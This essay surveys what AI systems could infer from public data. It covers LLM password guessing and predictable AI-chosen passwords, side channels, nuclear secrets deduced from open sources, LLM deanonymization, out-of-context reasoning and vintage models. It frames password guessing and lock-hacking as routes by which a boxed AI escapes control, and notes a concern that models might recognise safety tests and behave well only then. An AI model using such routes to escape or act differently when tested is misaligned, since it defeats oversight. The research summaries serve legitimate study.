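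General intelligence isn't enough to guess passwords without knowledge of how people choose them. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) gave three small language models 20,000 invented user profiles, with names, birthdates, hobbies and favourite words, and asked for ten likely passwords for each. None of the models found more than 1.34 percent of the passwords, while traditional methods, such as joining words and numbers by fixed rules, found between 17 and 31 percent. The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the title suggests, because the models had about a billion parameters at most and no special training on passwords, and both the users and their passwords were invented. The contrast with PassLLM suggests that the models failed because they lacked data about real passwords.

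Wider knowledge helps a model that has leaked passwords to learn from. In *PassGPT+* (2026), a password model that started from a general language model did significantly better than one trained from scratch on leaks. *KAPG* (2025) gives the example of the password "covid2019". A model trained only on older leaks may need millions of guesses to reach it, while a person who has followed the news would try it early.

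A language model could also collect the personal data itself. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) describes an attack in which a model searches a victim's social media and then generates the passwords that person is most likely to use. titotal's program can't do this because it has no internet access, but its training data might have included information about the employee.

### Passwords that a language model made up

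The easiest password for an AI to guess may be one that another AI chose. *Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the AI security company Irregular, shows how predictable such passwords can be. Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each in a new conversation. The answers looked strong, with up to 16 characters mixing capitals, digits and symbols, and an ordinary strength checker rated one at about 100 bits. But only 30 of the 50 passwords were distinct, and one came up 18 times.

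Someone who knew that this model had chosen a password would therefore have about a 36 percent chance of guessing it on the first try, though with only 50 runs, the true figure could be from about 24 to 50 percent. Irregular also estimated the entropy of a 16-character password from this model by adding up the uncertainty at each position, and got 27 bits, compared with 98 for a random one. The min-entropy, which matters more for a first guess, was only about 1.5 bits.

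A 20-character password generated by GPT-5.2 had an estimated 20 bits of entropy, instead of the more than 120 expected of a random password that long. For one of its characters, the model assigned the digit 2 a probability of 99.7 percent.

Both models are now several versions old, and a model that can run programs can produce a random password with one command. Irregular found that coding agents sometimes invented a password instead. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran the command when asked to "generate" a password, but could invent one when asked to "suggest" a password. Agents also put invented passwords into database settings that the developer might never read. A superintelligence trying to enter a system built by an earlier model could start by trying the passwords that model invented most often.

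For *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025), researchers had language models create passwords inspired by the personal details of 100 volunteers. According to Help Net Security's *Social data puts user passwords at risk in unexpected ways*, a password-guessing model called PassBERT found only 22 of 25,000 strong ones, or about 0.09 percent. PassBERT looks for patterns that people use, so the result shows only that these passwords don't resemble human ones. A guesser trained on the models' own passwords might have done much better.

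Personal details in a password help an attacker less when a proper random generator combines them. In *Making the Memorable Unguessable*, Adjei and Vargas Martin describe a method that cuts a person's details into four-character chunks, joins three of them at random, and inserts a random digit and a random symbol at random positions. Suppose there are 30 chunks and 10 symbols. An attacker who knows the method and all the details would still face about 490 million equally likely passwords, so 100 guesses would have about a one in five million chance of success. But a thief with a stolen hash of the password could test them all quickly.

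In the paper's test, however, a list of at most 50,000 candidates contained the right password for 70 of 200 users. That is far more than this arithmetic predicts, so the passwords in the test must have been less varied.

### The name of the first cat

titotal then makes the task look easier. The program finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. He argues that the chat log has zero, or close to zero, correlation with that name. In his own case, his parents adopted the cat from someone else, so the program would have to deduce the cat-naming habits of a person who met them once, 20 years ago.

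The program can do better than chance even if he is right that the chat adds nothing, because some cat names are much more common than others. Suppose there are 5,000 names in use and 1 percent of cats have the most common one. A name picked at random would be right once in 5,000 attempts, while the most common name would be right once in 100. With 100 guesses, the program could try the 100 most common names. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the note, which reduces 8.4 × 10¹⁷ possible passwords to a few thousand names.

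The chat might still help a little. Popular names change over time and differ between countries, and titotal expects the program to infer the employee's age and native language. The stranger who named the cat probably lived in the same country as the employee's parents and named it around the time they adopted it. These clues would help the program choose the right list of popular names, but they could not make an unusual name likely.

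NIST bars websites from prompting people with questions like "What was the name of your first pet?" when they choose a password. It also requires at least 15 characters for a password that is the only protection, which rules out almost every cat's name and titotal's ten-character password.

### Ways around the lock

The main objection to the thought experiment came from a commenter who wrote that it depended heavily on the phrase "using my chatlog alone". Computer systems made by people are full of flaws that other people exploit, so a superintelligence could presumably exploit them too. It might do so without seeing the lock's source code, because it would have read the code of many similar systems in training. A proof that it can't infer the password from the chat would only mean that it had to try something the proof didn't cover.

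The commenter's main example was the *side channel*, an unintended physical or behavioural trace that carries information about a secret. Suppose a lock checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. An attacker who can measure the delay can find the first character in at most 62 tries, then move on to the second. For a ten-character password, that takes at most 620 tries instead of 8.4 × 10¹⁷. The attack works even if the password is perfectly random, because the delay depends on the password. A programmer who anticipates the attack can prevent it by making every check take the same time.

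The sound of typing can be just as revealing. Zou, Wang and Duan recorded six people typing six-digit PINs on a 2020 MacBook Air and trained a model to recognise the keys from the noise they made. On 160 recordings not used in training, the model found the PIN within ten guesses 39 percent of the time. A model that used only the popularity of PINs, without the sound, succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. The attack depended on having recordings from the right keyboard. When the researchers trained the sound model on a different version of the MacBook Air, its success rate fell below 1 percent.

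The limits on guessing still hold, but a recording of the employee typing is evidence, and so are the message times if the chat log includes them. Whoever sets the password may not know how much evidence they are giving away.

titotal agreed that hacking the lock would be the smarter plan. He said he had only wanted an example of something an AI would want to do but couldn't, because the computation was intractable. He also objected to the form of the commenter's argument. Imagine, he wrote, that he claimed an AI in a box could kill everyone on Earth within a minute by making a burst of gamma rays. If someone proved that this was impossible, he could reply that the AI is far cleverer than he is and would think of something else. Some tasks really are impossible, in his view, so people who believe that a workable plan exists should have to show it.

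That is a fair reply to someone who assumes that a superintelligence can always find another way. It works less well for passwords, because other ways are already known and researchers have measured some of them. Someone forecasting what an AI will do can also reasonably ask for a specific plan before believing in an escape, but the owner of a lock has to consider attacks that nobody has yet described. A random password would protect against guessing from the chat log, but the owner would still have to check the timing, the microphone and the software.

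## Could it work out classified information or launch codes from public sources?

A launch code is a kind of password, so the limits on guessing random passwords also apply to it. A superintelligence that had read every book, newspaper and website would have one chance in 100 million of guessing a random eight-digit code on its first try, if no information about the code had leaked.

A random launch code is an *arbitrary* secret, because its owner could have used another value and the rest of the world would look the same. Most of what governments classify is unlike this because it is connected to facts outside the secret. The purpose of a new factory, for example, has causes and effects outside the factory, such as the staff it hires and the materials it buys. That makes it an *inferable* secret, because public facts would probably differ if the purpose did. Similarly, a weapon obeys the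 same laws of physics that universities teach.

### Eight zeros

A code that people choose for convenience isn't arbitrary in this sense. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who later founded the disarmament movement Global Zero, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the US Air Force had for years set the locks on its Minuteman missiles to 00000000. President Kennedy had ordered extra safeguards against unauthorised launches in 1962. *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (Nextgov, 2014) reports Blair's allegation that the Air Force chose the zeros because it worried more about delaying a real launch than about an accidental one.

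The Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used to enable a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) replied with evidence from the missile's unclassified technical manuals. According to the 1973 manual, the code switches would normally be set to eight zeros, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. In 1977 Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force, replaced the equipment so that crews needed a code they would receive only with a launch order. According to its own history of that year, which Blair quotes, it wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty, and this required removing the code from the launch centre.

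The manual gives the setting for "normal conditions", so the wartime setting may have been different, but then the checklist should have told the crew to change it. On these documents, Blair has the better case. The Air Force's own history also implies that the code, whatever its digits, was in the launch centre until 1977.

A random eight-digit code has 26.6 bits of entropy. If a reasoner who knew how military organisations behave gave eight zeros even a 1 percent chance, its first guess would be a million times as likely to succeed as a guess at a random code. It might not have needed to guess, because the digits were printed in an unclassified manual. Knowing the digits would not have been enough to launch a missile, because the crew underground still had to turn their keys.

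Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the launch codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*. If they generate the codes randomly, an outsider would need a leak to learn one, such as a message it could intercept and decrypt, a side channel or a careless person.

In 2021 the investigative group Bellingcat reported that American soldiers at European nuclear bases had put security details on public flashcard websites to help memorise them. The cards included secret words for signalling that someone was under duress. An AI could not have worked out those words by reasoning, but it could have found them with a search engine, and a system that reads everything would find such slips sooner than a person would.

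### A weapon design from open publications

In the spring of 1964, Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in California, asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only open publications. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the surviving records, identifies them as David Pipkorn and David Dobson. Livermore called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of how many more countries would get the bomb. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

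The laboratory gave Dobson and Selden unclassified computing help but kept them away from its weapons work. Their overseers communicated with them only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that an idea was right. They completed their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They learned whether it would work only after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

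Published records don't settle how well the experiment's design would have worked, though people often cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons have no design secrets left. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that the government has blacked out most of the evaluation. In the part that remains, the laboratory's own calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and its reviewers thought that confidence in the predicted explosive power was unwarranted. Wellerstein suspected that the design would have yielded a few kilotons at most. Records that the National Security Archive has since published weaken his case. A State Department notice called the design workable, and Frank told officials that the experiment had succeeded. But neither document contains the calculations needed to check this.

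The physicists also started with a lot of information. *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns Over the Ease of Nuclear* (Burr, 2003) recounts that General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was that the thing went off. That was only one bit of information for someone who had thought success and failure equally likely, but every later designer could learn from it that the work could succeed. Dobson and his colleagues could also read two decades of research that the wartime scientists had lacked. They reported possible security leaks, both at the laboratory and in print, so some of the information they used may not have been meant for the public.

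Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in the subject. He also thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. A superintelligence would presumably be more than able enough, and the experiment is good evidence that much of a scientific secret can be worked out from open science. But nobody can get access to fissile material by inference, and Burr considers that access the main barrier to getting a bomb.

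### A secret in share prices

Armen Alchian used a different kind of public evidence. He was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military, and he wanted to know which metal was essential to a new hydrogen bomb, but RAND's engineers wouldn't tell him. He looked up which companies produced each of the likely metals in a government yearbook and followed their share prices. One company's shares rose much more than the others', so he circulated a memo, "The Stock Market Speaks", naming the metal it produced, lithium. Two days later he was told to withdraw it.

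The memo is lost. Alchian recalled decades later that the shares had risen from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before a successful test in February. In *The stock market speaks*, Newhard (2014) identified the test of 1 March 1954 as the memo's most likely subject and looked up the actual share prices around that date.

| Date | Price of a share in Lithium Corporation |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 1953 | $3.50 |
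| 31 December 1953 | $5.13 |
| 26 February 1954, the last trading day before the test | $8.88 |
| 23 March 1954 | $13.13 |

The shares therefore passed $13 three weeks after the test, not in the December before it. They rose 73 percent in the two months before the test, but Alchian remembered writing his memo in January, when he could have seen only part of that rise.

Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested whether share prices from late 1953 could support Alchian's conclusion. Struby took the company's average weekly return from January to July as normal and added up the differences between actual and normal returns from August onwards. By mid-November the total was larger than chance would easily explain. But the result is fragile, because it is no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level if the normal period ends in June instead of July. The company also announced at the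 end of November that its nine-month earnings per share had risen from 3 cents to 26, so investors may have been responding to a good year in an industry that also supplied makers of grease and ceramics.

Alchian didn't need much information from the prices. Picking one metal from four equally likely ones takes two bits, and he already had a short list. *Popular Science* had speculated about lithium in 1952, and the *Wall Street Journal* linked it to a new hydrogen bomb on 28 January 1954, around the time of the memo. Newhard suggests that insiders may have helped push up the share price, at a time when the law did little to stop them. If so, Alchian could infer the secret from the price only because people who knew something had acted on it.

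The order to withdraw the memo may have been stronger evidence than the prices. Suppose Alchian was 50 percent sure from the prices that his memo was correct, and that RAND would suppress nine in ten correct memos but only one in ten wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the order should have made him 90 percent sure.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote it, said he had inferred the secret. He had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had never had a security clearance. He spent six months reading public sources, visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees with the Department of Energy's permission, although someone may have let classified information slip. His editors had sent the draft to the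 department to check its accuracy, and the department had replied that a significant part of it was secret.

The experts disagreed about whether public facts implied what Morland had written. Theodore Postol, who worked at a government laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the public literature did not reveal it. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the judge, Warren (1979), sided with Bethe and added that even where facts were public, Morland had needed expertise to recognise the relevant ones and make the right educated guesses.

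The judge's example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the classified power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. His calculation is a real counterpart to the story of the falling apple, but he already knew the physics and had to work out only one quantity.

Warren feared that the article would save a medium-sized country time in developing a hydrogen bomb by steering it away from dead ends. He did not think it would enable anyone to build one in a basement, because that takes a large industry and many skilled people. He barred publication, in what he believed was the first order of its kind in American history.

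The order lasted six months. That September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had worked out his own design without seeing Morland's. After the letter appeared, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, notes that Warren's opinion still serves as a precedent.

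Hansen's design was not as good as Morland's. A month after his article, Morland published corrections based partly on documents that had emerged during the lawsuit. Scientists at Argonne, another government laboratory, complained to a senator that the government's sworn statements in the case had in effect confirmed that Morland's design was broadly right. They argued that nobody could have learned this from unclassified sources.

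### Secrets made of public facts

The government's lawyers had argued that public information can become secret when someone has "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it. Officials call this *classification by compilation*. A 2009 executive order by President Obama allowed officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection revealed a sensitive connection that the separate items did not. Under the closely related *mosaic* argument, an agency may withhold a harmless-looking document because an adversary could combine it with others.

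Information theory supports the basic idea. For a secret X and two documents A and B, it is possible that

$$I(X;A,B) \;>\; I(X;A) + I(X;B)$$

Secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined, is the extreme case. A censor who checks documents one at a time can therefore approve every one and still release the secret. AI developers face the same problem when they delete a dangerous fact from training data but leave in other facts that imply it.

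The mosaic argument could justify withholding almost any fact, though, because officials don't know which other facts an adversary already has. Courts can't easily test whether a particular fact would help reveal a secret, because a full explanation might itself reveal it. A superintelligence would increase both the danger and the temptation to overclassify. A million public documents form about 500 billion pairs, far more than human reviewers could compare, but a machine could at least search for the pairs most likely to reveal something.

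American law goes further for nuclear weapons. Since 1946 it has treated information about them as secret from the moment anyone creates it, a doctrine known as *born secret*. The definition that Warren quotes covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, except what the government has declassified. The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment therefore needed security clearances for their own ideas. In 1978 the Department of Energy classified a list of questions about plutonium production that Morland had asked a congressman to submit. Because the definition doesn't depend on where the data came from, it seems to cover a design that an AI system worked out from textbooks.

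### What language models infer about people

The best recent evidence about combining scattered facts concerns private individuals. Language models can infer much more than a person's native language from their writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as their location, income, age and occupation. GPT-4's first answer was right about 85 percent of the time, and its top three answers included the right one about 95 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that using the model cost a hundredth as much as using human investigators. However, the answer key came from people who had studied the same profiles, so the scores measure agreement with careful readers more than the truth about the users.

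Naming the person behind an anonymous account is harder, because there may be thousands or millions of candidates. Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues automated the task in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026). Their system uses a language model to extract identifying clues from an account's posts, searches a database for people with similar clues, and has a model compare the closest candidates and decide whether any is a convincing match. They tested it by linking accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles, by matching users across Reddit's film communities, and by matching the earlier part of a Reddit user's history to the later part.

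In the best case, the system correctly matched 68 percent of the accounts, at a setting where 90 percent of the matches it proposed were right. The best older method matched almost none at that level of accuracy. Models have improved since, so current systems would probably do better. But the Hacker News users had openly linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers removed those links for the test. People who are trying to hide may write more carefully or have a chatbot reword their posts.

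An accuracy of 90 percent can also fall sharply outside a test. At the rates above, if 100 accounts have owners in the database, the system names the right person for 68 of them and a wrong person for about 8. If there are also 900 accounts whose owners are not in the database, and the system wrongly names someone for the same 8 percent of these, it makes about 70 more mistakes. Fewer than half of the names it gives would then be right.

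### From people to state secrets

These results support some fears about state secrets much more than others. An intelligence officer with an anonymous Reddit account or a sailor who complains online about a cancelled holiday leaves the same kind of clues as anyone else. The most exposed secrets are therefore those that depend on many people keeping quiet, such as who works for an agency or when a unit is about to leave. For weapon designs, the Nth Country Experiment is more relevant evidence than any test on Reddit users. None of this evidence suggests that a model could infer a random launch code.

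Researchers can also check a model's guesses against known answers, which someone inferring a real state secret usually doesn't have. In the historical cases, much of the confirmation came from insiders: Frank's remark, the order to withdraw Alchian's memo, and the government's court filings. A government that understands this can refuse to react, react the same way to right and wrong guesses, or plant false clues. A superintelligence that trusted its conclusions from public sources might then confidently believe the falsehood the government intended.

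An AI could check some inferences without an insider's help. If it concludes that a factory makes missiles, it can predict what the factory should buy next and look for the orders. A weapon design is much harder to check from outside. Wellerstein attributes American and Soviet confidence in their own weapons to thousands of test explosions, which both countries used to correct their equations.

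## Have AI systems inferred facts that were withheld from them?

A developer can try to keep a dangerous fact from a language model by deleting every passage that states it from the training data. The remaining text may still imply it, just as unclassified documents can together imply a classified fact. Whether a model can infer a missing fact is easier to test than whether an outsider could infer a state secret, because researchers choose what to withhold and know the right answer. Some have withheld a single name, and others everything written after a certain year.

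### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on statements like "City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney". None of the statements gave the city's real name or its distance from anywhere less than 2,000 kilometres away. When the researchers asked what City 50337 was, the model could answer that it was Paris.

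Anyone with a globe could work out the city from the distances. The first distance places it on a circle around Sydney. The second gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance normally shows which point is right. Surprisingly, the model answered without having the distances in its prompt or writing out any working. Each distance had appeared in a separate training example.

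A language model does *out-of-context reasoning* when it uses facts spread across its training data to reach a conclusion not stated in any of them. Treutlein and colleagues introduced the inductive form, in which the model uses many separate observations to infer something hidden.

The researchers hid the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and trained the model on about 5,000 statements about each, including distances with small errors added. Averaged over ten training runs, the model named the right city 56 percent of the time. No training example mentioned food, but the model also gave the right local food a probability of 57 percent when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The other four tasks did not involve geography.

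| What the researchers hid | What the model saw in training | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How biased a coin is | Single tosses | Direct answers were unreliable, but the probabilities behind them reflected the bias |
| A rule such as x + 14 | Single inputs and outputs | It could write a definition of most simple rules, but struggled with those that both multiply and add |
| Which two of five rules produced the data | Inputs and outputs, with no name for either rule | Poor, though better than the baseline |
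| Whether each variable is 0 or 1 | Whether sums of several variables are odd or even | It gave the correct values an average probability of 80 percent |

The last task resembles secret sharing, because a single statement may reveal nothing about any one variable. If X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, X1 could still be 0 or 1. But given a second statement, that X2 + X3 is even, X1 must be 1.

With the coins, the model had to combine many more examples. In 20 tosses, a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time gives 14 heads on average, and one that lands heads 80 percent gives 16, a difference that could easily be luck. The researchers calculated that telling the two apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. Models trained on the more biased coin gave a higher probability to the answer 0.8. From those probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen in 22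 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all 8 with GPT-4.

The models were much worse at combining two inferred facts. When a question required applying one hidden rule after another, GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6 percent.

The researchers also showed GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples along with the question. It did worse on every task than the models trained on those examples, and it essentially failed with the cities, the coins and the odd-or-even sums. But they didn't let it reason in writing, as current models normally would. A current model would presumably have little trouble finding Paris from a list of distances. Out-of-context reasoning also matters to developers because they can read what a model writes while it solves a problem, but can't read an inference it made during training.

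Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous in this way. Each of their datasets contained only clues to the hidden facts, whereas any clues in real training data are surrounded by irrelevant text. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which both were tested, and both models are now several generations old.

### Recognising a chatbot from its description

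In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model could recognise something it had only read about. They trained GPT-4o on questions and answers that described the habits of three made-up chatbots without giving examples. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no", always incorrectly, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. It answered "Pangolin" at least 84 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when it had seen no replies. This is a real inference but a weak one, because only Pangolin replies in German, and a person who knew the three descriptions would be nearly certain after one reply. GPT-4o failed to recognise the other two chatbots, and examples of Axolotl's style made it less likely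 to answer "Axolotl". The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability.

In a second experiment, the descriptions made later training work faster. The researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on answers with a rising share of words that begin with vowels. A model that had read about Axolotl began half its words with vowels after four rounds, while one that had not needed all seven to reach the same share. Imran and colleagues worry that a future system might likewise recognise a safety test from a few clues and a description it had read in training, and behave well only during the test.

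### Removing a whole subject

Deleting one fact leaves many clues to it, so a more cautious developer might delete the whole subject. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this with biological hazards in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about the hazards.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on background knowledge that could help someone misuse biology. Some questions were easy to answer without knowing the subject, for example because the right answer was the longest, so the researchers also scored the models without them. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did little better than guessing, though they matched the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. So the filtered models had not worked out the missing knowledge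 from the general science that remained in their training data.

The researchers then trained the filtered models further on the kind of text that had been withheld. The models remained substantially resistant to learning it through 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few dozen steps. But the filtered models could understand and use relevant text when the researchers put it in the prompt, so access to a search engine would remove much of the protection.

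A filter may also miss a lot. In another 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data, which reduced the model's lead over random guessing on questions about them by only about a third.

A superintelligence might infer more than these filtered models did, since they were small and answered without long reasoning. Some of what the filter removed was presumably arbitrary detail or experimental results, which even a more capable model could not recover unless other text contained traces of them. Other parts may follow from textbook science, as the two physicists in the Nth Country Experiment found with weapon design. A more capable model would recover more of this second kind, but a test score doesn't distinguish between the two.

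### The Einstein test

Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a discovery, then test whether it can make that discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. As El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) describes it, developers would train a system on all human knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis expects a system to pass within the next decade. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he offered the test as a sign of true artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

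A fair test needs other rules besides a cutoff date. In one protocol, the developers first submit their system and its training procedure. Independent experts then choose a historical breakthrough and assemble what people knew before it. They describe the problems scientists faced at the time, but must not draw attention to clues that look important only in hindsight. The system can ask for experiments, and a team of experts gives it the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. It can also design new experiments, which the team must carry out. To pass, the system must produce a theory that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

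Letting the system request experiments changes what the test measures, because the system is no longer limited to data that people had already chosen to record.

The 1911 cutoff also makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published special relativity in 1905. In 1907 he published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, now called the equivalence principle. Both would be in the training data, so a system would already have his starting point. It would still have to find the right equations, which took Einstein until 1915.

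### Models trained on old text

According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to ignore what it knows about later years does not reliably work, especially when that knowledge bears on a question only indirectly. The alternative is a *vintage model*, which is trained only on text written before a chosen date.

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on text written before 1900. Its earlier cutoff makes the Einstein test harder, because the model would also have to find special relativity and the equivalence principle. TypewriterLM, the subject of *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), has a cutoff closer to the one Hassabis suggested.

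*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion parameters. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. General relativity was 15 years old by then, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test. Its makers suggest other tests, such as whether a model like talkie could arrive at the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, or the ideas in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

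The researchers have begun with a simpler test, computer programming. Nobody had built a digital computer by 1930, so they put a few short programs in the modern language Python in the prompt as examples, and gave the model 100 attempts at each new problem. In the best case, the prompt included a program that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Its other correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. Models trained on the web did far better, though the vintage models have slowly improved with size.

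The researchers also measured talkie's surprise, in bits per byte of text, at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It increased for events after 1930, was especially marked for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

#### How later text gets in

Levine and colleagues' vintage model, talkie, is contaminated with later facts, although they call such models free of contamination by construction. When they asked an earlier, smaller version who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws he had signed from 1933 onwards. The 13-billion-parameter version also reproduces some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training data through a modern document with the wrong date in its records, or through an old book with a new introduction or footnotes.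 The researchers had built a filter to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some.

Modern text-recognition systems transcribe old pages more accurately than older systems do, but they sometimes insert modern facts, so the researchers used the older kind. Training the model to hold a conversation also exposed it to modern influence, because Claude models graded its replies and wrote the other side of some practice conversations. After this training, the smaller version of the model tended to answer in lists. A grader trained on modern physics could in principle also reward answers that are closer to it.

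*A Language Model from 1913* measures leaks of later text into the training data with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that there was none, because a model can fail to recall text it was trained on. The researchers add that even a correct answer about an earlier event might come from a modern account of it.

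A test on general relativity would be much more sensitive to leaks than a test of general knowledge. A single footnote saying that matter curves space could reveal the main idea, and the examiners might never find that footnote among billions of words.

### Can a language model make the leap?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs Can't Jump* that language models could not have come up with Einstein's theory. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes his reasoning. He accepts that models can deduce consequences from assumptions, find patterns in data, and choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when diagnosing a disease. But he thinks they can't invent a kind of explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

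Zahavy points out that models learn by comparing their predictions with the data and adjusting to reduce the error. Before general relativity, Newton's theory had almost no errors to correct. The main exception was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet. Zahavy expects that a system trained to reduce errors would have added a planet too. He believes Einstein got further because Einstein could imagine how it feels to fall freely, and that AI systems may need simulated worlds to act in before they can do something similar.

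*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two replies. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later derived Einstein's equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum field theory. He did not need to imagine a fall, but he already knew the answer, and quantum field theory did not exist in 1911. Farmer suggests that the key step was recognising that the mass that resists acceleration is the same as the mass that gravity acts on. If so, a model might take that step by comparing two descriptions, without any experience of falling.

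Besides failed predictions, a system can try to correct contradictions between its beliefs. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, but special relativity does not allow any influence to travel faster than light. Both theories were in print by 1911, so a careful reader could have found the contradiction without measuring anything. A system trained to make its beliefs consistent would have a reason to revise Newton's theory, even if every prediction it had checked was right.

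Zahavy concedes that a language model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, which weakens his case against Hassabis's test. The equivalence principle was one of those assumptions, and it would be in the training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff. His argument therefore applies better to a model with a 1900 cutoff.

Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that language models can't make such leaps but offer a different reason. Their example is Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in fixed amounts. They argue that no data pointed Planck to this idea, and that he adopted it because classical physics predicted an impossible infinite energy. In their view, a system will abandon its basic assumptions only if being wrong has physical consequences for it, and a trained language model with fixed weights faces none.

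The history does not fit this account very well. Planck first found a formula that matched new measurements of radiation, then looked for assumptions that would explain it. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) group his early formula with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, as equations that fitted the data before anyone knew the principles behind them. It is also unclear why the penalty for an error has to be physical. Training already penalises a model's mistakes, and a developer could make it penalise contradictions.

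Shalyt and colleagues are more cautious about what AI can't do. They divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. They find examples of AI contributing to the first two, but put a question mark under the third. They attribute this partly to what people have asked AI to do. Developers built many of the best-known systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, to make accurate predictions and did not need them to produce a theory.

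#### Small models and scarce data

Defenders of language models can reply that vintage models are too weak to settle the matter. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on over 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie had. The old text is also in worse condition. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, a model trained on raw machine transcriptions reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

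To see how much the old data limited talkie, the researchers trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on modern web text. The second model did better on standard tests, but the difference shrank by about half when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models did similarly well at understanding language and handling numbers.

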